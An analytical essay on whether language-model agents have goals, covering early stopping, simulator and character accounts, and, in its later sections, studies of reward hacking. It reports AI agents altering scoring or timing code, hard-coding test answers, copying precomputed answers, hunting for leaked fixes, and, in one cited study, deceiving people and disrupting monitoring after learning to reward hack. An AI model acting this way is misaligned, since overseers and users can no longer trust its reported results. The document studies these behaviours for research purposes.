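In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept consulting sources that they had judged useless. They stopped indiscriminately when told that they could stop, and used nearly all of their budget when given one instead. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions roughly doubled the number of queries to a failing source but didn't improve success.

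The AutoLab agents stopped when more work would have helped, while these agents continued when it wouldn't. A system that chose its actions by how much they advanced the stated goal should do neither. Models' tendency to stop too early is therefore only part of the explanation.

### Rival explanations

Everitt and colleagues read the logs to check whether low scores on their metric reflected poor planning, since a model that didn't see why the heights mattered would have little reason to measure them carefully. The models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro even wrote down what it should have done.

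A less obvious version of this explanation is that agents start with the right goal but lose track of it while dealing with an obstacle or a complicated subtask, as *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes. For example, an agent focused on stacking might stop trying to get accurate heights. It isn't clear whether this counts as a lack of effort, since keeping track of a goal is arguably an ability too.

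Models might also give up because they treat a task as impossible. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini grew longer as puzzles got harder, but shrank beyond a certain difficulty, even though the models were well below their output limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar drop and interprets it as a sign that the model implicitly considers the puzzle unsolvable. But when two agents took turns on the same kind of puzzle, they kept writing more as it got harder, and still failed. Either working in pairs made the puzzles seem solvable, or the drop has another cause.

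Some newer models still show this pattern. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to solve research-level mathematics problems, it wrote about 102,000 tokens per problem at the easiest level and 74,000 at the hardest. A model could want to solve a problem and still give up because it is hopeless, but models may misjudge which problems are hopeless. *RELIC* (2025) asked models to decide whether a string of symbols obeyed a given set of grammar rules. The models used sound methods on short strings but guessed more often as the strings got longer, even though the sound methods would still have worked.

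This explanation doesn't fit the block-stacking results, since a five-block task doesn't look impossible. It also doesn't fit most of the AutoLab runs. When agents chose to stop, they claimed in 87 per cent of their final messages that the work was complete.

Training for short answers fits the block-stacking results better. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to limit their output and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking many measurements. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving *N* discs takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models cut such lists short with remarks like "to avoid making this too long", although they could write a short program that generates the full list. Some of the apparent drop in effort on hard puzzles may therefore come from models avoiding long answers. But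 a general tendency towards brevity wouldn't explain why Fable 5.2 stopped sooner when the calculator was available.

Competing goals from training could explain that result, if the model prioritised avoiding forbidden tools or looking honest over the sum. They could also explain why agents stop early. Zheng and colleagues found that agents tend to stop right after submitting work, even though that submission was a new best only 26 per cent of the time on AutoLab. We would expect this if training had rewarded delivering something that looks finished. A model might pursue that goal with all its ability and still score poorly on Everitt and colleagues' measure, which covers only the goal in the prompt.

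A learned habit of wrapping up after each submission would produce much the same behaviour. The competing-goal explanation is consistent with premise 2, that the model is an optimiser, but the habit explanation doesn't require that premise. Both explanations count against premise 3, because either way the agent isn't doing all it can for the goal the user stated.

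## Whose goal it is when a predictor writes as someone

If an agent stops early because it has come to want work that looks finished, it is not obvious whose goal that is. People with goals wrote much of the text used in pretraining, and predicting it well means taking account of those goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives the example of a story continued by a Claude model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants it himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The story makes sense only given David's ambition, but that doesn't mean the network wants David to get the job.

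An invented chess game raises the same problem and is easier to analyse. A user asks a model to play as Marta, a strong player who wants to lose to her young niece without the niece noticing. Marta can choose between a strong move, a quiet mistake and a blunder that loses her queen. Suppose that in recorded games of this kind, players choose the strong move 30 per cent of the time, the quiet mistake 60 per cent and the blunder 10 per cent. The model plays the quiet mistake, so something appears to have the goal of losing.

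### Four possible owners of the goal

| Possible owner | Goal it might have | What to disturb | Sign that the goal persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | A low loss on recorded games | The weights or the records, during training | The loss comes down again |
| Network in one forward pass | Something it favours whoever is speaking | The speaker | The same bias in Marta's moves and the niece's |
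| Character | Losing unnoticed | Events in the story | Marta finds new ways to lose |
| Agent loop | Whatever the whole system selects for | The board, the tools or the saved notes | The system gets back on course |

Pretraining on these records favours matching the frequencies in the data, not losing for its own sake. A network that almost always played the quiet mistake would pursue Marta's aim more consistently than real players do, but it would have a higher prediction loss. Training the same way on games in which the aunts play to win would produce a network that plays to win.

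A single forward pass can't recover from a disturbance, so any goal of the network's own would have to appear across many passes, as a bias that isn't explained by the aims of the speakers it writes as. Suppose a network writes the moves of someone who is trying to lose a game to their niece. If the same network also writes the niece's moves and plays those to win, then losing was not the network's goal.

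Marta's goal comes from the text, so we can test it by changing the story. If the niece carelessly gives away her own queen, Marta should find a new way to lose. If the niece says she would rather have a real game, Marta no longer has a reason to lose and should start playing properly, much as the rats pressed the lever less once they had stopped liking the pellets.

The agent loop can have a goal that the character lacks. Suppose the software draws ten moves from the network and a chess engine picks the strongest. Each draw has a 30 per cent chance of being the strong move, so the chance that at least one of the ten is strong is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent. The loop therefore nearly always plays to win, even though the network wrote every suggestion as a woman who is trying to lose.

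### Characters with goals and a simulator without them

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) attribute the goals to the character the model plays. A chatbot's input begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as someone who fits that description would. The model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because the text so far fits many characters and each new line rules some of them out.

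Shanahan and colleagues borrow the word "simulator" from the pseudonymous writer janus and use it for the network together with the software that picks tokens from its output. The characters may appear to have beliefs and goals, but they hold that the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". In the chess game, the same simulator writes an aunt who wants to lose and a niece who wants to win, and it will stop writing both if the user asks for a recipe.

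We can explain how a simulator plays its parts by saying that the network has learned how such texts continue. The hypothesis that it also wants to play them well adds nothing to this simpler explanation. If it had that goal, we might expect it to steer conversations towards easy parts or resist being interrupted. Pretraining doesn't encourage either behaviour, because the network's predictions don't change the text it has to predict next.

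Sampling a reply several times can show how much about a character the text has settled. If a user regenerates the answer in which a chatbot reveals its object in Twenty Questions, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. One could likewise ask Marta why she wanted to lose and regenerate her answer several times. If she sometimes says she wanted to encourage her niece and sometimes says she wanted to get home early, the text had settled that she wanted to lose, but not why.

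Shanahan and colleagues use the same technique to sort false statements. A model that is making things up will give different answers each time it is asked. One that is playing an honest person with outdated information will repeat the same error, as when a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but its lies should depend on what the listener already knows. A dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, so a user could expose the dealer by playing both buyers. Ascribing an intention to a character therefore leads to testable predictions.

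A character's stated aims also influence how well a model performs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) discusses a set of questions that models mostly answered wrongly, with larger models doing worse than smaller ones. Researchers then added a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to tell the truth. Even so, 42 per cent of the answers were wrong. Describing the professor as truthful couldn't give the network facts it lacked.

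Shanahan and colleagues point out that a role-playing model that can send email or use a bank account can do real harm, even if it is only playing a thief. They also limit their account to models without further training, and say that the distinction between simulator and character may no longer hold once developers apply reinforcement learning.

### Predicting can take more ability than acting

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a predictor may need more ability than the people it predicts. Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The person who wrote the list could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, researchers writing a paper's results section only have to report what happened in their experiment, while the predictor has to anticipate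 it.

Mistakes can be hard to predict too. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's errors without being equally prone to error herself. To predict Marta's quiet mistake, the network has to identify the strong move she is avoiding and estimate what the niece would notice. Playing bad chess in this role is therefore poor evidence that a model can't play well.

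Yudkowsky also thinks that the simulator picture misdescribes how the network predicts. Predicting exactly what someone will say mostly requires working out who they are and what they are thinking, and people don't predict how a flint will chip by becoming like a flint. If this is right, the network might arrive at the quiet mistake by reasoning about aunts, without going through anything like an aunt's deliberation. The aunt's goal would still affect the output, but the network would be using it as a fact about someone else, as a detective uses a suspect's motive.

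Critics in the comments object that the title is about what trained models are, but the argument is about the task they are trained on. One says Yudkowsky falls back on the weaker claim that human ability is not enough to do the task perfectly. That claim seems correct, and it means the simulator may be much more capable than its characters. But it gives no reason to think the simulator has a goal, just as a program can predict a storm's path better than any person without having a goal for where the storm goes.

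### Sutton's objection to calling prediction a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that prediction can be a goal. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel suggests that language models have the goal of predicting the next token. "That's not a goal," Sutton replies. "It doesn't change the world." The tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. For Sutton, a goal is what makes one action better than another. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, but a model that only imitates text has no such standard.

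For pretraining, the argument fits MacDermott and colleagues' proof that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. The network does affect its loss, but Sutton wouldn't count that as a substantive goal.

The argument doesn't apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks. When a coding agent issues a command, the files change, the tests run on them, and the result determines the reward. The agent's output affects what it sees next, and some outputs are better than others by the standard Sutton asks for. Patel raises a similar case, a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton concedes that such models are "in some way given that goal to find the proof", but he regards mathematics as a special case, close to ordinary planning and unlike the physical world, where the consequences of actions have to be learned from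 experience. Software falls between the two, because an agent can't always deduce whether a program will crash on a particular machine and has to run it to find out. Sutton's concession ought to cover coding agents too.

Sutton also objects that a language model is never surprised in any way that matters, because an unexpected event doesn't change the model. The weights do stay the same after training, but Patel points out that models solving a maths problem notice when an approach is failing and try another. An agent that reads an error message does much the same. It lacks lasting learning, but that is different from lacking a goal, since people who can no longer form long-term memories can still have goals.

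Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

### What training on outcomes does to the character

Marks and colleagues argue that the character view mostly still holds after this further training. In their account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

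Their best evidence is that models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but only an assistant who sabotages code without being asked is likely to be malicious. The training therefore seems to have changed what sort of character the network was writing.

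Goals can also come from stories about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues note that its training probably never rewarded wanting to make paperclips, but that this is a standard goal for dangerous AIs in fiction.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes is a harder test, because the score for winning doesn't depend on who is playing. If developers reward the model only when Marta wins, training will push it towards always playing the strong move. Several different changes could produce this behaviour and earn the same reward. Training could turn Marta into someone who secretly wants to win, teach the network to switch to a different character whenever a chessboard appears, or give it a habit of playing strong chess regardless of who is speaking.

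Marks and colleagues give an example in which this matters for honesty. Developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows the results but lies about knowing them. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, when someone mentions the Olympics. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know the results, so no character lies, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. Marks and colleagues call a mechanism that chooses between characters a "router", and suggest that a router could keep users hooked even if no character wanted to.

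To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to look at behaviour that training did not reward. If Marta's character has changed, she should also try to beat her niece at cards, but if the model has only learned a chess habit, her card games should stay as they were. The insecure-code results look like a change of character, but those experiments trained models on example answers, so they are weaker evidence about agents trained on long tasks scored by outcome.

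Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained by reinforcement learning from scratch have mastered Go without any human characters to draw on. They expect language models to reuse the characters from pretraining because these already provide a flexible way to act on goals. Their impression is that their account didn't become less useful during 2025, when training after pretraining grew substantially. But in a shorter summary of the essay, Anthropic worries that longer and more intensive training may make models less like characters.

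### A coin toss outside the character's lines

The most awkward result for a pure simulator view comes from an experiment in which the model wrote as a user rather than as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, a task that Claude likes, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with the sides swapped in half of them, it generally favoured the outcome that Claude prefers. Before its assistant training, the same model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

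A predictor with no stake in the result should treat the coin as fair. The test for a goal of the network's own is meant to detect this kind of bias, which the user's aims don't explain. Marks and colleagues offer several interpretations. The network may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, or it may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. The Assistant's traits may also have carried over into every character the network writes. Repeating the test with text about an assistant that has the opposite tastes could help separate these interpretations. If the bias reversed, it would depend on the character in the text, whereas an unchanged bias would make a preference of the network's own more likely.

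Other behaviour is evidence against a strong goal behind the characters. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. They say this is typical, and that outside conversations they usually see no more sign of coherent goals than in a model that has only been pretrained.

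Today's assistants therefore add a layer to the chess game, because the network writes the Assistant and the Assistant plays Marta. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own aims aside, from unfaithful ones, such as an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. One could test which kind the Assistant is by creating a conflict between its aims and Marta's. The user might mention in passing that they are studying the game to improve at chess. If Marta's moves then get better although nothing has changed in the story, the Assistant's wish to help has overridden her wish to lose.

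### Which desires an interpreter should ascribe

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these wishes are real. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) notes that if people produced similar text, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative answers. He asks which beliefs and desires, if any, would explain a model's output. An interpreter could explain the quiet mistake by a desire to lose, to portray Marta convincingly or to please the user. Dennett's approach is to choose the desire that predicts best, which depends on how much of the behaviour the interpreter considers. Marta's desire to lose predicts the moves during the game. A desire to please the user also predicts that the user will get the recipe after asking for it. Both ascriptions can be right because the desires belong to different owners.

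In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desires" for states we can ascribe on the basis of behaviour without settling whether they are genuine desires. He attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) maintains that the search for a physical location leads nowhere and that someone must eventually decide between quasi-beliefs and real ones. That decision makes no difference to predicting chess moves. The thread is also a plausible place to locate Marta's wish to lose, since the wish stays with the text if another server takes over the conversation and is absent from the network's other conversations.

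Jonathan Birch draws a different conclusion from the same facts, that characters are projections in the user's mind (Keeling and Street, 2026). He reasons that several models may contribute to a single conversation, which leaves no continuous mind to identify with the character. That may be a good argument about minds, but it is less convincing about goals in the behavioural sense. If another model takes over halfway through the game and Marta still finds ways to lose, her goal has persisted through a severe disturbance. A projection in the user's mind also cannot explain why an agent keeps repairing a program while nobody is watching.

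Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Marta's losing moves would show only a disposition to act. Showing an internal representation would require evidence from inside the network that it represents the lost game and that this representation affects its moves. Researchers have found similar internal evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

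### The driver who signals

People, like models, can be described as only doing what training taught them to do in a given context. When a driver on the way to work pushes the indicator lever, we would normally say that the driver wants to warn other cars in order to change lanes, take the exit, get to work and be paid. But we could also say that years of commuting have trained a chain of responses, so that approaching the exit triggers a lane change and changing lanes triggers the signal. Unlike the first account, the second explains why the driver sometimes takes the exit for work on a Saturday, on the way to see a friend.

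*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* extends the point to thinking. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", and nobody concludes from this that they can't really add.

The redescription shows that "it was trained to respond like that" doesn't rule out a goal, but not that every trained response has one. If the exit is closed and the driver finds another route, the destination explains the behaviour, while the Saturday mistake looks like habit. Planning may itself be a trained response to an unfamiliar road, just as a model can learn a habit of searching.

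The comparison with the driver fits the Assistant better than it fits Marta. The driver's wish to be paid lasts through weekends and changes of subject, whereas Marta's wish to lose ends with the game. Training has built the Assistant's preferences into the weights, so they return in every new conversation.

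## Short paths to the stated goal

Premise 3 is that a model takes the shortest path to satisfying any stated goal. Agents that stop with most of their time unused aren't doing all they can to reach the goal in the prompt, but they may still be taking a short path to something that looks finished. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "short" means. A short path could be the simplest rule that fits the training data, the fewest steps to finishing, or a way of meeting the letter of an instruction that defeats its purpose.

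### Three short paths in one coding task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and supplies 40 tests. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The tests include 2000, which was a leap year, and 1900, which wasn't.

The simpler rule "divisible by 4" correctly identifies leap years from 1901 to 2099, so a model trained mostly on recent dates could have learned it without seeing an exception. If an agent relied on this rule, its function would fail the test for 1900, even if the agent spent an hour writing documentation.

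An agent that knows the full rule can write it in one edit, run the tests and stop. That is about as few steps as the task allows, and the user gets what they wanted.

An agent could also copy the 40 years and their answers from the tests into a table and have the function look them up. The function would pass every test but be useless for any other year. The table is longer than the real rule and probably takes more steps to produce.

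| What the agent writes | Simplest rule that fits familiar examples | Fewest steps | Letter against purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Divisible by 4", with long documentation | Yes | No | No, it fails a test |
| The full rule, in one edit | No | Yes | No |
| A table of the 40 test answers | No | No | Yes |

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it produced 2,900 lines that matched the test inputs to memorised answers, which is similar to the table but on a much larger scale.

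The shortest path to a stated goal sometimes defeats the task's purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log file. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 came across a file that the task description hadn't mentioned, with the answers already worked out, and copied them in two calls.

People who warn about relentless optimisers are mostly worried about the letter defeating the purpose. When a score is involved, this is reward hacking.

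### A boat race without a finish

Reward hacking is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It drove in circles collecting power-ups and never completed the race, so its path was not short in any ordinary sense. If, for example, finishing takes a minute and earns 500 points, while each circle takes five seconds and earns 100, then circling earns 1,200 points in the same minute, and reinforcement learning will favour it.

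The boat program also had no instruction to misread. It learned from points, and nothing in its training indicated that the designers cared about the race. A language model usually has a written request and has been trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by such requests, so similar behaviour in a language model has more possible explanations.

### How often models do it

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reported tests in which models that were asked to produce faster or better programs altered the code that timed or scored those programs. According to Rogero, the rate of reward hacking on one optimisation task was 80 per cent.

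Rates were much lower in other tests. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as processing data and speeding up programs, and recorded whether they used any of six kinds of exploit. Every task could be solved honestly. Some tasks also had a harder version, with more data or tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
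|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate also varied by type of task, and for o3 it ranged from 7.5 per cent on data processing to 14.5 per cent on speeding up programs. The samples were small, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. Honest solutions typically took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, so Thaman suggests that models turn to exploits when an honest solution takes much longer than the shortcut.

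This gives premise 3 some support, but not much. Even o3 used no exploit in about four out of five runs on the harder versions. Most of the cheating also seems to have been unnecessary. When Thaman made the environment harder to exploit, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate only fell from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

Exploits were also more common when Thaman linked several steps into a chain. A longer chain offers more chances for an exploit, so the rate should rise somewhat. If each step had an independent 2 per cent risk, the total would be 4 per cent for two steps, 10 per cent for five and 13 per cent for seven. Instead, the rate jumped at five steps and then levelled off. The fifth step was the first that Thaman scored on hidden data, so models couldn't check their own work on it. They may cheat more when they can't tell whether an honest answer is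 good enough.

Models released in 2026 still reward hack. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Rogero also cites a review in which the software company Cursor judged that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on a coding benchmark came from retrieving a known fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all of them attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less.

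Open models behave similarly. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested mostly open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 20 hard tasks taken from large open-source projects. Nearly every model searched for the answer, even though Gui had removed the solutions and cut off internet access. The models typically tried to solve the problem first and searched when they got stuck, and they rarely searched on easy problems. A model that always took the quickest way to pass the tests would sometimes search first, especially on a problem that looked hard, so the usual order suggests that cheating is often a fallback.

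These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ. Zhao and colleagues, for example, measure reward hacking by the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, not by looking for cheating. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones check whether the features work together. An agent that passes 98 per cent of the visible tests and 70 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 percentage points. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program.

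A gap like this can come from memorised answers, but also from an honest programmer building parts that don't fit together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap reflects a lack of skill. The measure shows that passing visible tests is poor evidence that a program works, but it probably overstates how often agents game the tests.

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change their assessment of a model. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing, measuring length by how long a human expert takes. Counting detected cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those runs gave 71 hours. METR considers none of these figures reliable. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent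 software.

### Four explanations

A model that alters a scoring script might be trying to get a high reward. It might instead be following an instruction literally, such as "make the reported time as low as possible". It might be repeating a habit that earned rewards in training, without considering the score. Or it might have misread the request and expect the user to be happy with the result.

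These explanations can all fit a single run, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the situation.

| Explanation | Someone forbids the shortcut | The grader's preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model wants reward | It continues if it expects the grader to reward the shortcut anyway | Its behaviour changes to match |
| It pursues the literal instruction | It stops, because the ban is now part of the instruction | No change |
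| It repeats what training rewarded | It may continue, especially on tasks like those in training | No change without further training |
| It misreads what the user wants | It stops if the ban clears up the misunderstanding | It changes only if the model takes the grader as a guide to the user's wishes |

The table lists the explanations separately, but more than one could apply at once. For example, a model could have a habit of altering scoring code and also misjudge whether a particular user minds.

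### Forbidding the shortcut

METR tried several additions to the prompt in its 2025 tests, and Rogero reproduces the results. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent. Asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70 per cent, as did a long appeal explaining that the program would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95 per cent.

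The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests around 20 runs for each wording, so the differences may be due to chance. But a model that was following the literal instruction, or had misunderstood it, should have stopped much more often. "Cheat" is vague, and a model might not think the word applies to its behaviour. It is harder to see altering a timer as a method the designer intended.

A more specific ban works better in some settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, the model is a sales agent that is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, it has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer.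 The researchers then explicitly told the models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting.

In the sales setting, the ban reduced cheating to almost zero. This fits a model that had misunderstood its instructions or read them literally, since one that wanted to reach its quota at any cost would still have had a reason to log the sale. The ban had much less effect in the programming settings. A habit from training would explain the difference, because developers train models heavily on programs that have to pass tests and probably less on sales records.

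Some apparent cheating also seems to come from models not knowing what else they are allowed to do. In a data-entry setting, one task file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models they could skip tasks they couldn't solve, the rate of such inventions fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7 per cent. A similar option helped less in the programming settings.

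### Asking the model

AISI asked models that had attempted to cheat whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not always mention the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

But a model that wanted a high score would also have a reason to call its behaviour acceptable, so its answers alone can't show which explanation is right. The reasoning that models write while working is better evidence. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which a misunderstanding can't easily explain. In many other cases, the written reasoning didn't discuss the cheating.

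Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 per cent of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. Models often presented the exploit as the efficient or practical choice. One model's reasoning noted that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed without making the code much faster, and described this as simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm. The model distinguished the reported speed from the actual speed, but doesn't seem to have treated the difference as a reason to stop.

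### Changing what the grader prefers

If models seek reward, their behaviour should depend on what they believe the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues found this dependence in o3, and it tended to grow during reinforcement learning. In a simpler test, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. This was among the settings with the highest rates of gaming. The result is weaker evidence, though, because a model might take the remark about points as a hint about what it is supposed to answer.

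Two other settings avoid this problem because a model can game them only by departing from its instructions. In one, a customer-service model had to end every conversation with a link to a page where the customer could rate the model, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for angry customers than for satisfied ones. In the other, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a rival assistant. Neither setting was among the three with the highest average rates, so concern for ratings seems to affect behaviour less when nobody has stated which action scores best.

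In the most serious case so far, METR and Redwood Research found that when agents in a security evaluation gave a reason for joining an attack, it was most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Højmark and colleagues warn against treating reward hacking as proof that a model wants reward. A model might always skip difficult tests because doing so worked in training, without thinking about the reward. A model that does want reward may behave well whenever it believes that good behaviour earns points. They also report that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, so most of training doesn't seem to involve thoughts about grading.

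### What training strengthens

Training has a large effect on reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploits in 0.6 per cent of V3's runs and 13.9 per cent of R1-Zero's. The two models' training differs in other ways, so the gap may not be due to reinforcement learning alone. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after training for reasoning, and gaming increased in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. It rose by an average of 43 per cent in settings without coding and by 301 per cent in coding settings.

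The increase was largest in the kind of task these models had practised, as the habit explanation predicts. But it also appeared in unfamiliar settings, so training must have strengthened something more general than particular tricks. That could be a desire for reward, or just a greater readiness to notice how a task is scored. More capable models may also find exploits they couldn't find before. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that before this training, some of the models had trouble getting far enough in the data-entry setting to cheat.

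How far a habit spreads seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised a trained tendency to hack coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. This would be hard to explain if every model trained by reward came to want reward.

Gui thinks the models search for existing answers because they learned this shortcut in training environments where answers had leaked. Different models used similar sequences of commands, which fits this view, but Gui did not have access to the models' training, so this explanation remains a conjecture. There is better evidence that training can strengthen a behaviour nobody asked for. Rogero describes how OpenAI used a scoring model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher, and later versions of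 ChatGPT kept bringing them up. Talking about goblins didn't help those versions achieve anything, and no user had asked for it, so habit is the natural explanation.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether the way developers describe the shortcut during training matters. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, worked better.

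This is hard to explain if training strengthens only the rewarded action, because that action was reward hacking in both cases. It seems to matter whether the model was disobeying when it earned the reward, just as models trained to write insecure code became malicious only when nobody had asked for such code. The experiment is better evidence of what models learn from reward hacking than of why they do it. Rogero also says that researchers poorly understand why the method works, and that it has known gaps.

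No single explanation covers all the evidence. Misunderstanding and literal reading explain much of the gaming that disappears after a clear instruction. Habit explains why gaming is most persistent in coding, and a desire for reward best explains the experiments in which o3's behaviour followed the grader's preferences. Only literal reading and the desire for reward involve pursuing a goal, and a model that wants reward isn't pursuing the goal the user stated.

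### People and targets

People game targets too. The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The sales setting has a close human equivalent. In 2016 American authorities fined the bank Wells Fargo 185 million dollars because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission.

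Examinations produce similar behaviour. In a 2003 study of Chicago's elementary schools, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year, for instance by changing pupils' answers. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Many more teachers drill pupils on the kinds of question that usually come up. This breaks no rule, but it can raise marks without teaching pupils much.

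We can't compare these figures directly with the rates for models, since a school year and a coding task offer very different opportunities for shortcuts. But all four explanations also apply to people. An employee may want the bonus or take the quota literally. A teacher may drill past papers out of habit, and a student may sincerely believe that memorising model answers is studying. We could try to tell these explanations apart much as we would for models, by abolishing the bonus or changing the examination and seeing who carries on.

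An employee receives a bonus and can spend it, whereas a network never receives its reward, so wanting money needs less explanation than wanting reward. But people can game a target while understanding the problem. The bank's employees knew what an account is for, and a teacher who corrects a pupil's answers has to know the right ones. Gaming a target therefore doesn't show that a model lacks understanding.

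## Consistent pursuit of a goal or inconsistent error

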